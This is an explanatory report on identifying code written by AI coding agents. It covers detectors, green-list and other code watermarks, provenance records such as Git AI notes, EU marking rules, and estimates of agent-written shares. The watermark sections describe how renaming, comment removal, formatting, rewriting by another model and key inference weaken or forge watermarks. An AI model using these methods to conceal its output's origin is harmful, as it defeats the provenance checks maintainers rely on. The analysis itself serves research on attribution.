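Snippet detectors are designed to classify a complete piece of code with a single origin. Both *Droid* and *AICD Bench* keep only samples of 6 to 300 lines that form a valid syntax tree, which excludes most one-line fixes and many fragments of larger functions. They also leave out files that look automatically generated and code with very long lines, both of which are common in repositories.

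Suppose Claude Code adds two lines to a 200-line login file that Omar wrote years ago. If a detector examines the whole file, 99% of its evidence is Omar's code. If it examines only the two new lines, it has almost nothing to measure. Those lines also have to use Omar's variable names and fit his structure, so they are partly in his style. If Dana then renames a variable and removes a comment before committing, the two lines have three contributors. Horikawa and colleagues make the same objection to applying GPTSniffer and DetectCodeGPT to commits.

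The way agents work widens the gap. A model in a benchmark typically reads a task description and answers once. An agent reads the surrounding files, and often instructions about the project's conventions, then revises its code when tests or style checks fail. By the time it commits the code, the project has influenced much of what a detector would measure.

Many projects also run a formatter, such as Black for Python or Prettier for JavaScript, before each commit or as a condition of merging. The formatter sets spaces and line breaks by fixed rules, so it would erase the uneven spacing that DetectCodeGPT uses as a sign of human authorship. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) is named for this kind of clue, but whitespace in a formatted project mostly reflects the formatter's rules. Formatting could also increase false alarms, because it gives everyone's code the tidy, standard appearance that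 led DetectCodeGPT to misclassify human code as machine-written.

A formatter leaves names and comments alone and changes little of the program's structure. A detector could rely on these features instead of layout, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues largely did for human programmers. But detectors that used structure did worst on new types of code in *AICD Bench*, and a developer or an agent can easily change names and comments.

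Researchers have nevertheless used code classifiers to measure AI use in real projects. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied one to commits from the top 1,000 GitHub repositories, and another group used one to estimate the share of AI-written Python functions by country. These estimates, like those from commit detectors, are only as accurate as the error rates used to correct them. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on its benchmark, but its false-positive rate is 20% in a repository where models wrote 6% of the code. It would flag about 24% of that code, and correcting for the benchmark's error rates would give an estimate of 23%, nearly four times the true share.

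## Can models watermark the code they write?

A watermark is a pattern that the company running a model deliberately puts into the output so that a matching test can find it later. Because the company chooses the pattern, it can calculate in advance how often a person's writing would match it by chance. By contrast, detectors that rely on a model's coding habits have error rates that vary between projects, because some people share those habits. Watermarking works well for ordinary prose, but code gives a model far fewer choices, which leaves less room for a pattern.

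### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the scheme that several code watermarks build on. A language model normally gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to them. The watermark adds some steps before each draw:

1. A function combines a secret key with the previous token, or the previous few, to produce a number.
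2. A random number generator starts from that number and puts a fraction *g* of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list.
3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token using the adjusted scores.

Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If green and red tokens are equally likely as groups, the chance of drawing a green one rises from 50% to 88%. But if one red token has a 99.9% chance, that chance stays at 99.3% or higher. The watermark therefore affects the output mainly where several tokens are plausible. A simpler version forbids red tokens altogether, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues reject it because it would sometimes stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". In code, it would sometimes forbid the bracket needed to close an expression.

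To test a text, someone with the key recreates the list for each position and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require the model. If *G* of the *T* tokens are green, the test score is

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)).

The numerator is how many more green tokens the text has than expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number, so *z* measures how surprising the count would be if the writer didn't know the lists. In one example, with *g* = 0.25, a 36-token passage had 28 green tokens, where 9 were expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when *z* exceeds 4, which should happen for about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts.

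The test detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages of news-style prose. Most of the passages it missed had low entropy, meaning that the model was nearly certain of each next token.

Such a low false-positive rate would remove the main weakness of the commit detectors. If agents wrote 6% of commits, and a test found half of those and wrongly flagged 3 in 100,000 human commits, 99.9% of its flags would be correct. For the most precise commit detector, about a third would be.

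The calculation assumes that the colours in a person's text behave like independent coin flips, and repetition breaks this assumption. If "i" happens to be green after "(", every "(i" in a programmer's file adds another green token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. This prevents false alarms caused by repetition but leaves fewer tokens to count in repetitive code.

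### How syntax weakens the signal

Syntax determines many of the tokens in code, which weakens a watermark just as it weakens tests of predictability. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a loop that adds up the elements of an array, which a person and a model would probably write the same way.

Suppose *g* is 0.5 and the watermark makes 75% of tokens green wherever the model has a choice. In 200 tokens of prose, about 150 are green. In 200 tokens of code, syntax might fix 160 and leave 40 free. About 80 of the fixed tokens are green by chance, and the watermark makes about 30 of the free tokens green, for a total of about 110.

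| Text and tokens counted | Tokens | Green | *z* | Chance of a score this high without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, all tokens | 200 | 150 | 7.1 | under one in a trillion |
| Code, all tokens | 200 | 110 | 1.4 | 8% |
| Code, free tokens only | 40 | 30 | 3.2 | 0.08% |

The fixed tokens add no evidence but increase the random variation, so leaving them out more than doubles the score. The score is still below 4, which would take 64 free tokens, or 320 tokens of code if one in five is free. A test that counted every token would need 1,600 tokens of code.

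Increasing δ makes more of the free tokens green, but it also causes mistakes, and one wrong word usually does more harm in code than in an essay. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model was about to write "sum" after "return", which was correct. The watermark had put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green list, so the model wrote "mean" and the program failed.

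### Watermarking only the free tokens

Lee and colleagues designed SWEET, a scheme that watermarks only the positions where entropy exceeds a threshold. The detector selects positions the same way and counts the green tokens among them.

They tested it on StarCoder, an open model for writing code, using three sets of Python problems. The table shows the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt. For each watermark, the table uses the setting that kept the most programs working while reaching an AUC of at least 0.9.

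| Problem set | No watermark | Green list | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

SWEET did much less damage than the ordinary green list, but the model still lost more than a quarter of its correct solutions on DS-1000, which covers data science. StarCoder is much weaker than the models behind current coding agents, so their losses might be different.

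At a false-positive rate just under 5%, SWEET detected 84% of the watermarked solutions on HumanEval, 55% on MBPP and 65% on DS-1000. If agents wrote 6% of the code, between 41% and 52% of SWEET's flags would be correct, only a modest improvement on the commit detectors. The threshold had to be this lenient because the programs were short. The human solutions to these problems average 57 tokens. If one token in five were free, a solution of that length would have about 11 free tokens, and *z* would be only 3.3 even if all of them were green. When the model wrote whole classes instead of single functions, SWEET detected 92% of them at the same false-positive rate.

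SWEET also needs more information than the ordinary test, which requires only the key. To find the free tokens, the detector has to recalculate how certain the model was at each position by running that model or a similar one, ideally with the original prompt. Lee and colleagues found that using LLaMA2-7B to check code from the larger LLaMA2-13B hardly affected detection, perhaps because the two models had the same training data. Replacing the real prompt with generic ones, such as the first line of a function, made detection worse, but it was still better than with the ordinary green list.

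A coding agent's prompt is much harder to replace than a short problem statement. By the time Claude Code edits Omar's login file, its prompt may include Dana's request, several other files and the output of failed tests, and the repository records little of this. The agent may be almost certain to use a particular variable name because it has read the rest of the project, but a detector without that context may treat the name as a free choice. Each mistake like this adds uninformative tokens to the count and moves the result back towards the 1.4 in the earlier example.

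### Choosing between equivalent forms

Another kind of watermark hides information in the choice between equivalent ways of writing the same operation. For example, `total += x` and `total = total + x` do the same thing in most programs, so a watermark could use the first to represent 0 and the second to represent 1. Variable names and the order of independent statements can carry information in the same way. Programmers used code replacement and reordering to watermark software to deter piracy long before language models could write code.

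A scheme like this can work on finished code, so it doesn't interfere with how the model generates it, and the program still works if the alternatives are equivalent. The detector needs the list of alternatives and the key but not the model or the prompt. Lee and colleagues object that the alternatives depend on the programming language and that anyone who knows the rules can undo the changes.

*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) reports tests of a scheme that stores each bit of a hidden message in several places and recovers it by majority vote. If edits have a 10% chance of flipping each copy, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The tests used Python solutions that GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick wrote for 250 problems. GPT-4.1's programs were longer and had room for 92 bits on average, or 2.9 copies of each message bit, while Llama-4's had room for 52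 bits, or 1.6 copies.

The watermark in GPT-4.1's code scored 78.8% for robustness against reordering operands, as in changing "a + b" to "b + a", and between 95.6% and 100% against every other structural change tested. Every file had room for at least 32 bits, but these were complete programs, and a one-line fix might have room for one bit or none.

A company can also train the model to produce a pattern. *SWaRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for some outputs over others. In its tests, the ordinary green list and SWEET both detected code well on most problem sets but made significantly more programs fail. *SWaRL* had the highest first-attempt success rate of any watermark on all four sets. On two of them it also did better than a comparison model trained without a watermark, probably because of the extra training. A strong watermark therefore conflicts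 less with working code than the early results suggested, at least for complete answers to short problems.

### Renaming, reformatting and rewriting

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated how much editing a watermark in prose could survive. Suppose all 1,000 tokens of a text are green and someone who knows the lists changes 200 of them in the most damaging way. Each change can turn two tokens red, because a token's colour also depends on the token before it. The text would still have 600 green tokens and a *z* of 6.3.

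Watermarks in code are more fragile because the free tokens are concentrated in a few places. Lee and colleagues replaced variable names with random strings in 273 watermarked programs. When they renamed every variable, SWEET's AUC fell to about 0.8, because names make up a large share of the free tokens. In the earlier example, if 20 of the 40 free tokens were names, renaming them all would leave about 25 green tokens instead of 30 and reduce *z* from 3.2 to 1.6.

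Comments are prose, so the model has more choice of words there than in the surrounding code. But they have a similar weakness, because they can be removed without affecting what the program does. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) found that removing them significantly reduced detection by SWEET and by EWD, another leading code watermark. It proposes marking only the parts of a program that are likely to survive such changes and where a different token is unlikely to break the code.

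Reformatting should matter less for schemes based on names or structure. It can still change the tokens for spaces and line breaks, and therefore the green lists for the tokens that follow. A project's automatic formatter would remove any part of a watermark stored in the layout.

Rewriting by another language model is much more damaging. *RoCoMark* (2026), published in November, reports that providers can no longer extract existing code watermarks after a model rewrites the program without changing what it does. It attributes this to training, which prepared the watermarks for simpler edits than a language model makes. It proposes a scheme designed to withstand such rewriting but describes the general problem as still pressing.

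Ordinary editing can damage a watermark in public code even when nobody is trying to hide the code's origin. A developer might have Claude Code draft a function, ask Codex to tidy it, and then rename a few variables to match the project. Any watermark in the draft would probably be much weaker afterwards. If Codex added its own watermark, a test could correctly identify Codex as the source of the current wording but not show that the original design came from Claude Code.

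### Small changes, open models and private keys

A watermark test on a commit can use only the lines that the commit adds. Suppose each line has ten tokens, two of them free. A two-line fix then has four free tokens, and *z* is only 2 even if all four are green. A commit that adds 60 lines has 120 free tokens, and *z* is about 5.5 if 75% are green. Claude Code's median commit changes 60 lines, some of which are deletions, so the test might work on perhaps half of its commits, provided nobody had edited the code and the detector could identify the free tokens.

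Shorter changes could still be informative when combined. If one account made 100 two-line commits and an agent wrote all of them, the 400 free tokens would give a *z* of 10. A researcher could also estimate an agent's share of a project without identifying any single commit. If the agent wrote 6% of the new code, about 51.5% of all free tokens would be green instead of 50%, and it would take about 17,800 free tokens to get a *z* of 4. Because the difference is so small, the researcher would first need to check that older code written by people averages 50%.

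These methods require the company running the model to apply the watermark. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it themselves. The green list is an extra step in the program that draws tokens, so users can leave it out. A pattern trained into the model, as in *SWaRL*, is harder to leave out, though further training might weaken it. Even if every commercial agent used a watermark, code without one could therefore still have been written by AI.

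If a company publishes the key, any maintainer can run the test, but anyone can also produce code that passes. Lee and colleagues warn that someone with a leaked key could put a model's watermark on text that the model didn't write. Even without the key, an attacker could work out the lists by querying the model on the order of the square of the vocabulary size, or about 2.5 billion times for 50,000 tokens. This is harder if each list depends on several preceding tokens, but then a single edit changes the lists for several tokens after it.

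If the company keeps the key private, only the company can run the test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest offering it as an online service. A maintainer would then have to submit code to a separate service for each company and trust the answers. Testing against many keys also slightly increases the risk of false alarms. If all 63 agents on the list by Robbes and colleagues had their own keys, the chance of a false match would rise from 0.003% to about 0.2%.

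### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide systems generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty applies to any company offering such a system in the EU, wherever it is based.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explicitly exclude source code, "regardless of whether it is composed of text characters", even though it fits their definition of text as characters or numbers that people can read and interpret. The exclusion also covers scripts, database queries and configuration files, and may extend to comments that are an integral part of the code. The law firm Stephenson Harwood also notes that the guidelines define source code broadly.

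According to the guidelines, the duty exists to protect people from deception and doesn't target content that people aren't meant to interpret, verify or act on. This reasoning fits pull requests poorly, because maintainers read them to do all three. Still, the exclusion is clearly worded and applies whether or not anyone reads the code. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

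The duty may still apply to text that an agent writes about its code. The guidelines apply the duty to agents when their actions produce text that people will see. William Fry, another law firm, concluded from the draft guidelines that the exclusion probably doesn't cover separate documentation or explanations. On that reading, the duty would apply to a pull request description. A company might argue that the exclusion covers commit messages, because it also mentions "contextual information" that forms an integral part of the code. An exemption for internal business output wouldn't help with public repositories, because the output must stay inside the company.

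The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. It requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, while accepting that they may be less reliable there than in very long text. Companies may restrict the detector for such text to verified experts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) interprets the code as exempting anything shorter. Claude Code's median commit message is 73 words, probably around 100 tokens, so most of its messages would need no watermark even if the duty applied to them. A long pull request description could exceed 200 tokens and, as prose, would be easier to watermark than the code, but the watermark would be lost if the developer rewrote it.

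Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that summer gave companies until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. Both dates have passed, so the marking duty now applies to old and new systems, though not to content generated before 2 August. According to Freshfields, companies also have until 2 February 2027 under the code of practice to make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each one. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

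### Do coding agents use watermarks?

No major coding agent has been confirmed to watermark the code it writes. According to the European Commission, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the section of the code of practice for providers. That section commits them to marking the kinds of output that Article 50(2) covers. The guidelines exclude source code, so the signatures are not evidence that Claude Code, Codex or Copilot watermarks it.

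The attribution settings in Claude Code and Codex don't show whether the code is watermarked either, because they control visible trailers and footers. A company could add an imperceptible watermark and keep both its key and its existence private. But the watermark would help someone examining a commit without visible attribution only if the company provided a test for it or shared the key.

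## Can authorship be recorded so that it survives editing and merging?

When a coding agent edits a file, the program that runs it can identify which lines changed. Detectors and watermark tests try to recover this information later from the finished code. Several tools instead save it at the time of the edit in a provenance record, which links lines of code to the agent, model and session that produced them. Making the record is fairly simple, but keeping it attached to the right lines while people edit, rebase and merge them is much harder.

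### How Git AI records a line

Git AI is an open-source extension to Git that works with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Copilot and several other agents. Git AI's documentation describes three steps:

1. Git AI adds hooks to each agent, which run before and after the agent uses a tool. When the agent has edited a file or run a command, the hook creates a checkpoint.
2. The checkpoint compares the files with the previous checkpoint and labels the changed lines as the agent's. Lines that the developer changes between the agent's edits get a human label.
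3. When someone commits the work, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a list of lines and attaches it to the commit as a Git note.

A Git note is text that Git stores separately and files under a commit's identifier, so adding one changes neither the commit nor its message. Suppose Claude Code wrote 15 lines of Dana's login file and a 40-line test in one session. The note would look roughly like this, followed by the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the session:

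```
src/login.py
  session_1 12-19,24-30
tests/test_login.py
  session_1 1-40
```

Git's "blame" command shows who last changed each line of a file, and Git AI has its own version of the command. According to the Git AI 1.0 announcement, it finds the commit that last changed a line, looks up the line's original number in the record for that commit, and shows the agent's name if there is a match. Otherwise the line keeps Dana's name, whether Dana typed it, pasted it from a chatbot in a browser, or let an agent write it while the hook was broken.

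Git AI attributes everything produced in an agent's session to that agent, including text that no model wrote. If Claude runs a command that generates a database script, for example, Git AI attributes the script to Claude's session, according to the tool's *Changelog*. This helps someone tracing a fault, but it can inflate an estimate of how much code models write.

### When a person changes the line

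If Dana then fixes line 15 of the login file by hand, the documentation implies that the tool credits the line to Dana, even if the fix changes only one letter. But the tool seems to keep some trace of the earlier version. The project's introductory page, Git AI's *git-ai*, shows a sample commit that is 92% AI, 6% human and 2% "mixed".

Another example on that page has 104 added lines, 28 by humans and 76 by AI, and counts 47 of the AI lines as "accepted". If a person later changed the other 29, the AI share is 73% with those lines counted as AI-written and 45% without them. Recording the edits makes this choice visible, but someone still has to decide how to count the changed lines.

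### Rebases and squash merges

Rebasing or squashing commits gives them new identifiers, while their notes would normally stay attached to the old ones. Git AI detects these operations on the developer's computer and writes new notes, typically within a tenth of a second. After a rebase, it copies the attribution for the lines in the final version. After a squash, it merges the original notes into one. If Dana squashes the three commits in the login pull request, the new note lists Claude's 54 remaining lines and leaves line 15 to Dana, whereas a co-author trailer could show only that Claude contributed something.

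The documentation for whogitit, which also uses Git notes, warns that squashing commits loses their individual notes. It suggests using an ordinary merge, writing a summary note by hand, or relying on a comment in the pull request.

Maintainers often squash commits by clicking a button on GitHub. The merge then runs on GitHub's servers, where Git AI on Dana's laptop can't reach it. A project therefore needs an automated workflow on GitHub to carry the notes over to the squashed commit, and Git AI's instructions for teams include adding one to each repository. The documentation also lists gaps in support for Git's file-renaming command and two less common commands that alter history.

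The transfer has sometimes failed. In June, Git AI (2026) reported that several teams had found notes missing or attached to the wrong work after squash merges, rebases and pull requests from forks (contributors' own copies of a project). It fixed those cases, and later rewrote this part of the program because some teams were losing attribution under heavy load. It now tests the program with random sequences of rebases, squashes and similar operations.

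Authorship can also go unrecorded when an agent is updated. Copilot's command-line tool and Codex's desktop app changed the names of their tools, and Cursor added a new one. Each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated to handle it. The agent's untracked work then looks human-written, as it does when a trailer is missing.

### Getting the record into the public copy

Git does not upload or download notes with commits by default. The guide *using git notes for ai context* lists the settings needed to transfer them. Git AI transfers its notes automatically, but someone who copies Dana's project without the tool has to request them. Outside contributors usually can't push notes to the main project, so the project's workflow has to collect the notes from their forks.

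Notes can also fail to upload. *fix* (peckfly, 2026), a proposed repair to Git AI, reports that some repositories rejected the notes because older entries had placeholder e-mail addresses or empty messages. In repositories receiving about 1,000 commits an hour, so many developers updated the notes at once that some uploads were lost. Git AI now offers such projects a separate server for notes. This may suit a company, but if a public project used a private server, outsiders could no longer download the attribution with the code.

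OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026 to work on Codex, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), a summary of a report in The New Stack. They are to build tools that show companies what they get for their spending on agents. Git AI's website says it "is now part of OpenAI". The command-line tool is still free and still supports competing agents, and its open-source licence lets others continue developing it independently. But OpenAI now controls a tool that companies use to compare Codex with its rivals.

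### Agent Trace and other formats

Provenance records are more useful if different tools can read them. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format, which Cognition and Google's Jules team helped draft, according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*. Each record lists the files that changed, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the lines that came from each conversation. It can label the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The "unknown" label lets a tool distinguish missing information from human work.

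Many of the other details are optional, so a record that marks lines 1 to 50 of a file as written by AI can be valid even if it omits the commit, the tool and the model.

The line numbers in an Agent Trace record apply to a particular commit, so a squash merge can leave the record pointing to a commit that isn't in the main branch. Agent Trace leaves this problem, and the choice of where to store records, to the tools that adopt it. It partly helps by providing a content hash, a short code calculated from the text of a group of lines, which a tool can use to find those lines after they move. But if someone changes one letter in a 26-line group, the tool can no longer use the hash to find any of the 26 lines.

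The format is still at version 0.1.0, and its own example fails its published rules, which accept only two-part version numbers such as "1.0". In April, *Agent Trace* (2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, rated the format "Assess" and reported early interest from teams that wanted better traceability.

Attested Delivery's *ADR 0005* counts at least four competing, incompatible specifications for recording authorship: Agent Trace, Git AI's notes, git-creep, and the "Assisted-by" trailer. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes combining file attribution with a replayable record of the conversation. spinellis.gr's *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) makes a simpler proposal, that developers add headers such as "AI-Tool" to each commit message. Everyone who copies the repository would get those headers, but the headers would describe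 whole commits instead of lines.

### Copilot's link to its session

GitHub's cloud agent records its work without any extra tool. It commits as Copilot and credits the person who assigned the task. Since March 2026, its commits have also included an "Agent-Logs-Url" trailer with a permanent link to the session log, which GitHub recommends for finding out why Copilot made a change, during review or in a later audit. GitHub did not specify in its announcement who can open a log, so the public may not be able to read the logs linked from a public repository.

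Anyone can type such a trailer, but the session log is on GitHub's servers, so a reader with access could check whether the session produced the commit. This makes the record harder to fake than an ordinary co-author line. The record covers only one agent, however, and a squash merge can drop the link or leave it on a commit that also contains Dana's lines.

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature can protect a record from tampering. To sign a commit, a program uses a private key to calculate a signature from the commit's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that a person or program with access to the private key signed exactly those contents. It doesn't show who or what wrote the code.

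A commit's signature covers its message. If a developer signs a commit that has a co-author line for Claude, the signature shows that nobody has changed the line since, but not that it was true. If the line is missing, an agent may still have signed with the developer's key. The signature on a cloud agent's commit is better evidence of authorship if only the agent's service can use the key.

A commit signature does not cover Git AI's note, which Git stores separately. Someone with permission to push notes could change "session_1 1-40" to "session_1 1-4", and the commit's signature would remain valid. Another open-source tool, agentdiff, signs the attribution record itself, including the agent, the model and the line ranges. That signature would expose later changes to the record, but a developer who controls the key could still sign a false record.

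Rebasing or squashing also creates new commits that the old signatures don't cover. *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026) proposes separate trailers for people, bots and AI tools, with a signature over the commit's tree hash, which identifies the state of all the project's files after the commit. It is meant to preserve attribution through rebases and squash merges, but the signature can match only if every file ends up the same. If Dana's three commits are the only new work, the squashed version has the same files as the third commit, so that commit's signature still matches. But if Omar has merged a change to another file in the meantime, none of the three signatures will match.

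A build attestation is a signed statement about how a build system produced a program, including which source code and settings it used. SLSA, a common framework for such statements, lets projects add their own fields. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* suggests copying the "Assisted-by" trailers from new commits into such a field. Users of the program could then see the disclosures without searching its commit history. But if contributors disclosed only two of ten agent-written commits, the attestation would list only those two, and its signature would still be valid.

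### Comparing the methods

| Method | Works by line? | Survives a squash merge? | Reaches the public copy? | Resists forgery? | Needs the developer's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git AI | Yes | Yes, if Git AI or its workflow handles the merge | If someone uploads the notes | No | Yes |
| Agent Trace | Yes | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | No, the format has no signature | Yes |
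| Copilot session link | No, by commit | Only if the new message keeps it | The link does, but the log may not | Partly, if the reader can check the log | No, once the developer chooses this agent |
| Commit signature | No, by commit | No | Yes | Yes, but it does not identify what wrote the code | Yes, except for cloud agents |
| Build attestation | No, by build | Includes only trailers that survive | If the project publishes it | Protects the list, not its truth | Yes, for the original trailers |

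Better protection against forgery would do little to reveal undisclosed agent work, because people who want to hide an agent don't need to forge anything. They can choose not to install Git AI, or turn off the trailer and sign the commit as usual. Copilot's cloud agent gives the developer less control over the record, but the developer can choose a different agent.

### Privacy and cost

A session transcript can contain passwords, customers' details or confidential plans, so since version 1.0 Git AI has kept transcripts out of the repository, with only a link in the note. They stay on the developer's computer unless a team chooses to store them on a server with access controls and filters for secrets. This precaution is reasonable, but an outsider may see that "session_1" wrote a line and have no way to check it. agentdiff, by contrast, includes an excerpt of the prompt in its record, which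 makes the excerpt public if the record reaches a public repository.

Employers could also use these records to monitor staff. Git AI's paid version reports AI use by contributor and helps managers see who uses agents effectively. Git AI says that it does not log keystrokes, that ordinary dashboard users see only their own figures, and that only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript. But team leaders can still see usage figures and may judge people by them.

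The main drawback is having to set up the tool on every developer's machine and in every repository. Git AI is advertised as "zero-overhead" because it works in the background, but its changelog includes fixes for high memory use and for large operations that could stall Git. A company may accept these drawbacks to learn which agents produce code that survives review. A volunteer who sends one fix to a public project gets almost none of that benefit, so these records will probably be much more common inside companies.

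### No independent test of accuracy

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of how accurately Git AI, or any similar tool, attributes code. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* answers the question "How accurate is Git AI?" by saying that agents report exactly what they write and that Git AI never uses heuristics to detect AI code, but it gives no error rate. A direct report is a much better starting point than a guess from style, but Git AI doesn't always have one. When a commit has no note, it can infer the agent from a known e-mail address or account name, the same markers that researchers search for.

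A good test would have people and agents make known edits in ordinary projects, merge them in the usual ways, and compare Git AI's notes line by line with who actually wrote the code. It would also have to count the developers who never installed the tool. Suppose that Git AI captures 98% of agent-written lines on machines where it is installed, that 95% of those records survive merging, and that agents write equally many lines for each developer. The public notes would then identify about 84% of all agent-written lines if 90% of developers had installed the tool, but only about 9% if 10% had. Even perfect capture and merging would raise that 9% only to 10%.

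## How much public code do agents write, and what do the counts measure?

So few developers keep provenance records that no one can use them to count agents' work. Published estimates instead use markers, writing style, or data that only the hosting platform has. Estimates for 2026 range from under 1% to 45%.

The largest count comes from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on its own platform. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests, or about 110 million, up from 17% in March. At the other extreme, *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, found markers on less than 1% of the commits to 15 widely used projects.

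Other marker counts fall in between. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers pull requests that name an agent as co-author. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) tracks marked pull requests on public GitHub day by day. A scan for markers published in August 2026 covers the repositories behind the most used software packages.

Two other estimates are indirect. Louis Abraham grouped pull request descriptions by their vocabulary, in a project that Gruber (2026) describes. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues applied a classifier to Python functions.

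| Source | Unit | Sample | Signal | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, on GitHub's report | Pull requests | Whole platform | First draft by a detected agent | September 2026 | over 40% |
| Gruber, on Abraham's project | Pull request descriptions | GitHub | Vocabulary | Mid-2026 | 45% |
| Amplifying | Pull requests | Sample of public ones | Markers | To 27 September 2026 | 32.5% |
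| Amplifying | Pull requests | Sample of public ones | Markers | To 31 October 2026 | 21% |
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects | 128,018 on GitHub | Any agent file or marked commit | 21 February 2026 | 22.2 to 28.7% |
| AI World | Pull requests | 1 million repositories | Agent as co-author | May 2026 | 10% |
| Horikawa and colleagues | Commits | 1,226 established repositories | Markers | June 2025 to August 2026 | about 6% |
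| Critical-package scan | Commits | 5,682 repositories | Four kinds of marker | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| RedMonk | Commits | 15 projects | Two kinds of marker | January to June 2026 | under 1% |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions | US developers | Classifier | End of 2024 | about 30% |

Almost every row measures something different. Pull requests include every proposed change, while commits on a project's main branch include only changes a maintainer accepted. Maintainers may be rejecting most AI submissions, so RedMonk's low figure is compatible with their complaints about a flood of them.

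### What GitHub's 40% covers

Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub counts pull requests whose first draft came from an agent it could detect. A pull request still counts if Claude Code drafts it and a person rewrites most of it. The count doesn't measure lines of code, and GitHub describes it as a minimum. Neither Rojas nor EconoTimes lists the agents GitHub can detect or the signals it uses.

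GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, and rough arithmetic suggests that most of the 110 million pull requests in September were private. If they made up at least 40% of that month's total, the total was at most 275 million. Wayne (2026), in *The LLMs yearn for the spines*, used GitHub's search to count about 110 million public pull requests over the eight months from January to the start of September, an average of about 14 million a month.

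The monthly number has probably grown since. On 31 October, Amplifying counted about 207,000 pull requests marked by Claude Code and estimated that they made up 19.8% of that day's public pull requests. That implies about a million public pull requests a day, or 31 million a month. At that rate, even if agents had started every public pull request in September, about 79 million of the 110 million they started that month would have to be private.

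This is only an approximation because the sources count in different ways, but small errors could not explain the gap. The gap also means the headline figure is a poor measure of how much public code agents write. Only 31 million of the 275 million pull requests are public, so raising the agent share of public pull requests from 10% to 60% would raise the platform-wide share by less than six percentage points.

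The same figures show that pull requests without a detected agent also grew, from about 90 million in March to up to 165 million in September. September had about six times as many agent pull requests as March, so March had about 18 million. That was 17% of March's pull requests, which implies a total of about 108 million, including the 90 million without a detected agent. People may have worked more, or more people may have joined, and some of the increase could come from ordinary bots or from agents that GitHub failed to detect.

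Figures from different years of GitHub's reports may not be comparable because the definitions have changed. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* calls the same 986 million both pushes and commits, although one push can upload many commits. For the 2026 report, GitHub recalculated earlier years' pushes to match its current definitions. Rojas gives 34.3 billion commits for the latest year and 12.9 billion for the year before, a 2.7-fold increase. Comparing the 34.3 billion with the old 986 million would give a 35-fold increase.

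The pull request figures have also become harder for outsiders to check. Researchers have often used GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events going back to 2011. According to ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub*, this feed has contained almost nothing but pushes since mid-2025, so it heavily undercounts pull requests. RedMonk avoided it for a similar reason and took its data directly from GitHub's API.

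### Under 1% or over 4%?

RedMonk chose five small, five medium and five large projects, judging size by the number of contributors. It favoured C projects because many of the most critical small projects are written in C. It then searched about 24,000 commits from the first half of 2026 for an agent listed as the author or an AI tool named in a co-author trailer, and found one or the other in only a few dozen.

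The August scan covered the GitHub repositories behind the most-depended-on packages in 16 registries, the services where developers download ready-made components. It looked for RedMonk's two markers and two others: "Assisted-by" trailers that name an AI tool or model, and attribution formats specific to one tool. It found markers on 4.13% of commits from the same six months.

To find out why the results differed, the scan's author ran both sets of markers on both sets of repositories, leaving out merge commits:

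| Repositories | Markers | Commits | Marked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 | RedMonk's two | 17,323 | 94 | 0.54% |
| RedMonk's 15 | All four | 17,323 | 182 | 1.05% |
| Critical packages | RedMonk's two | 308,354 | 11,002 | 3.57% |
| Critical packages | All four | 308,354 | 12,720 | 4.13% |

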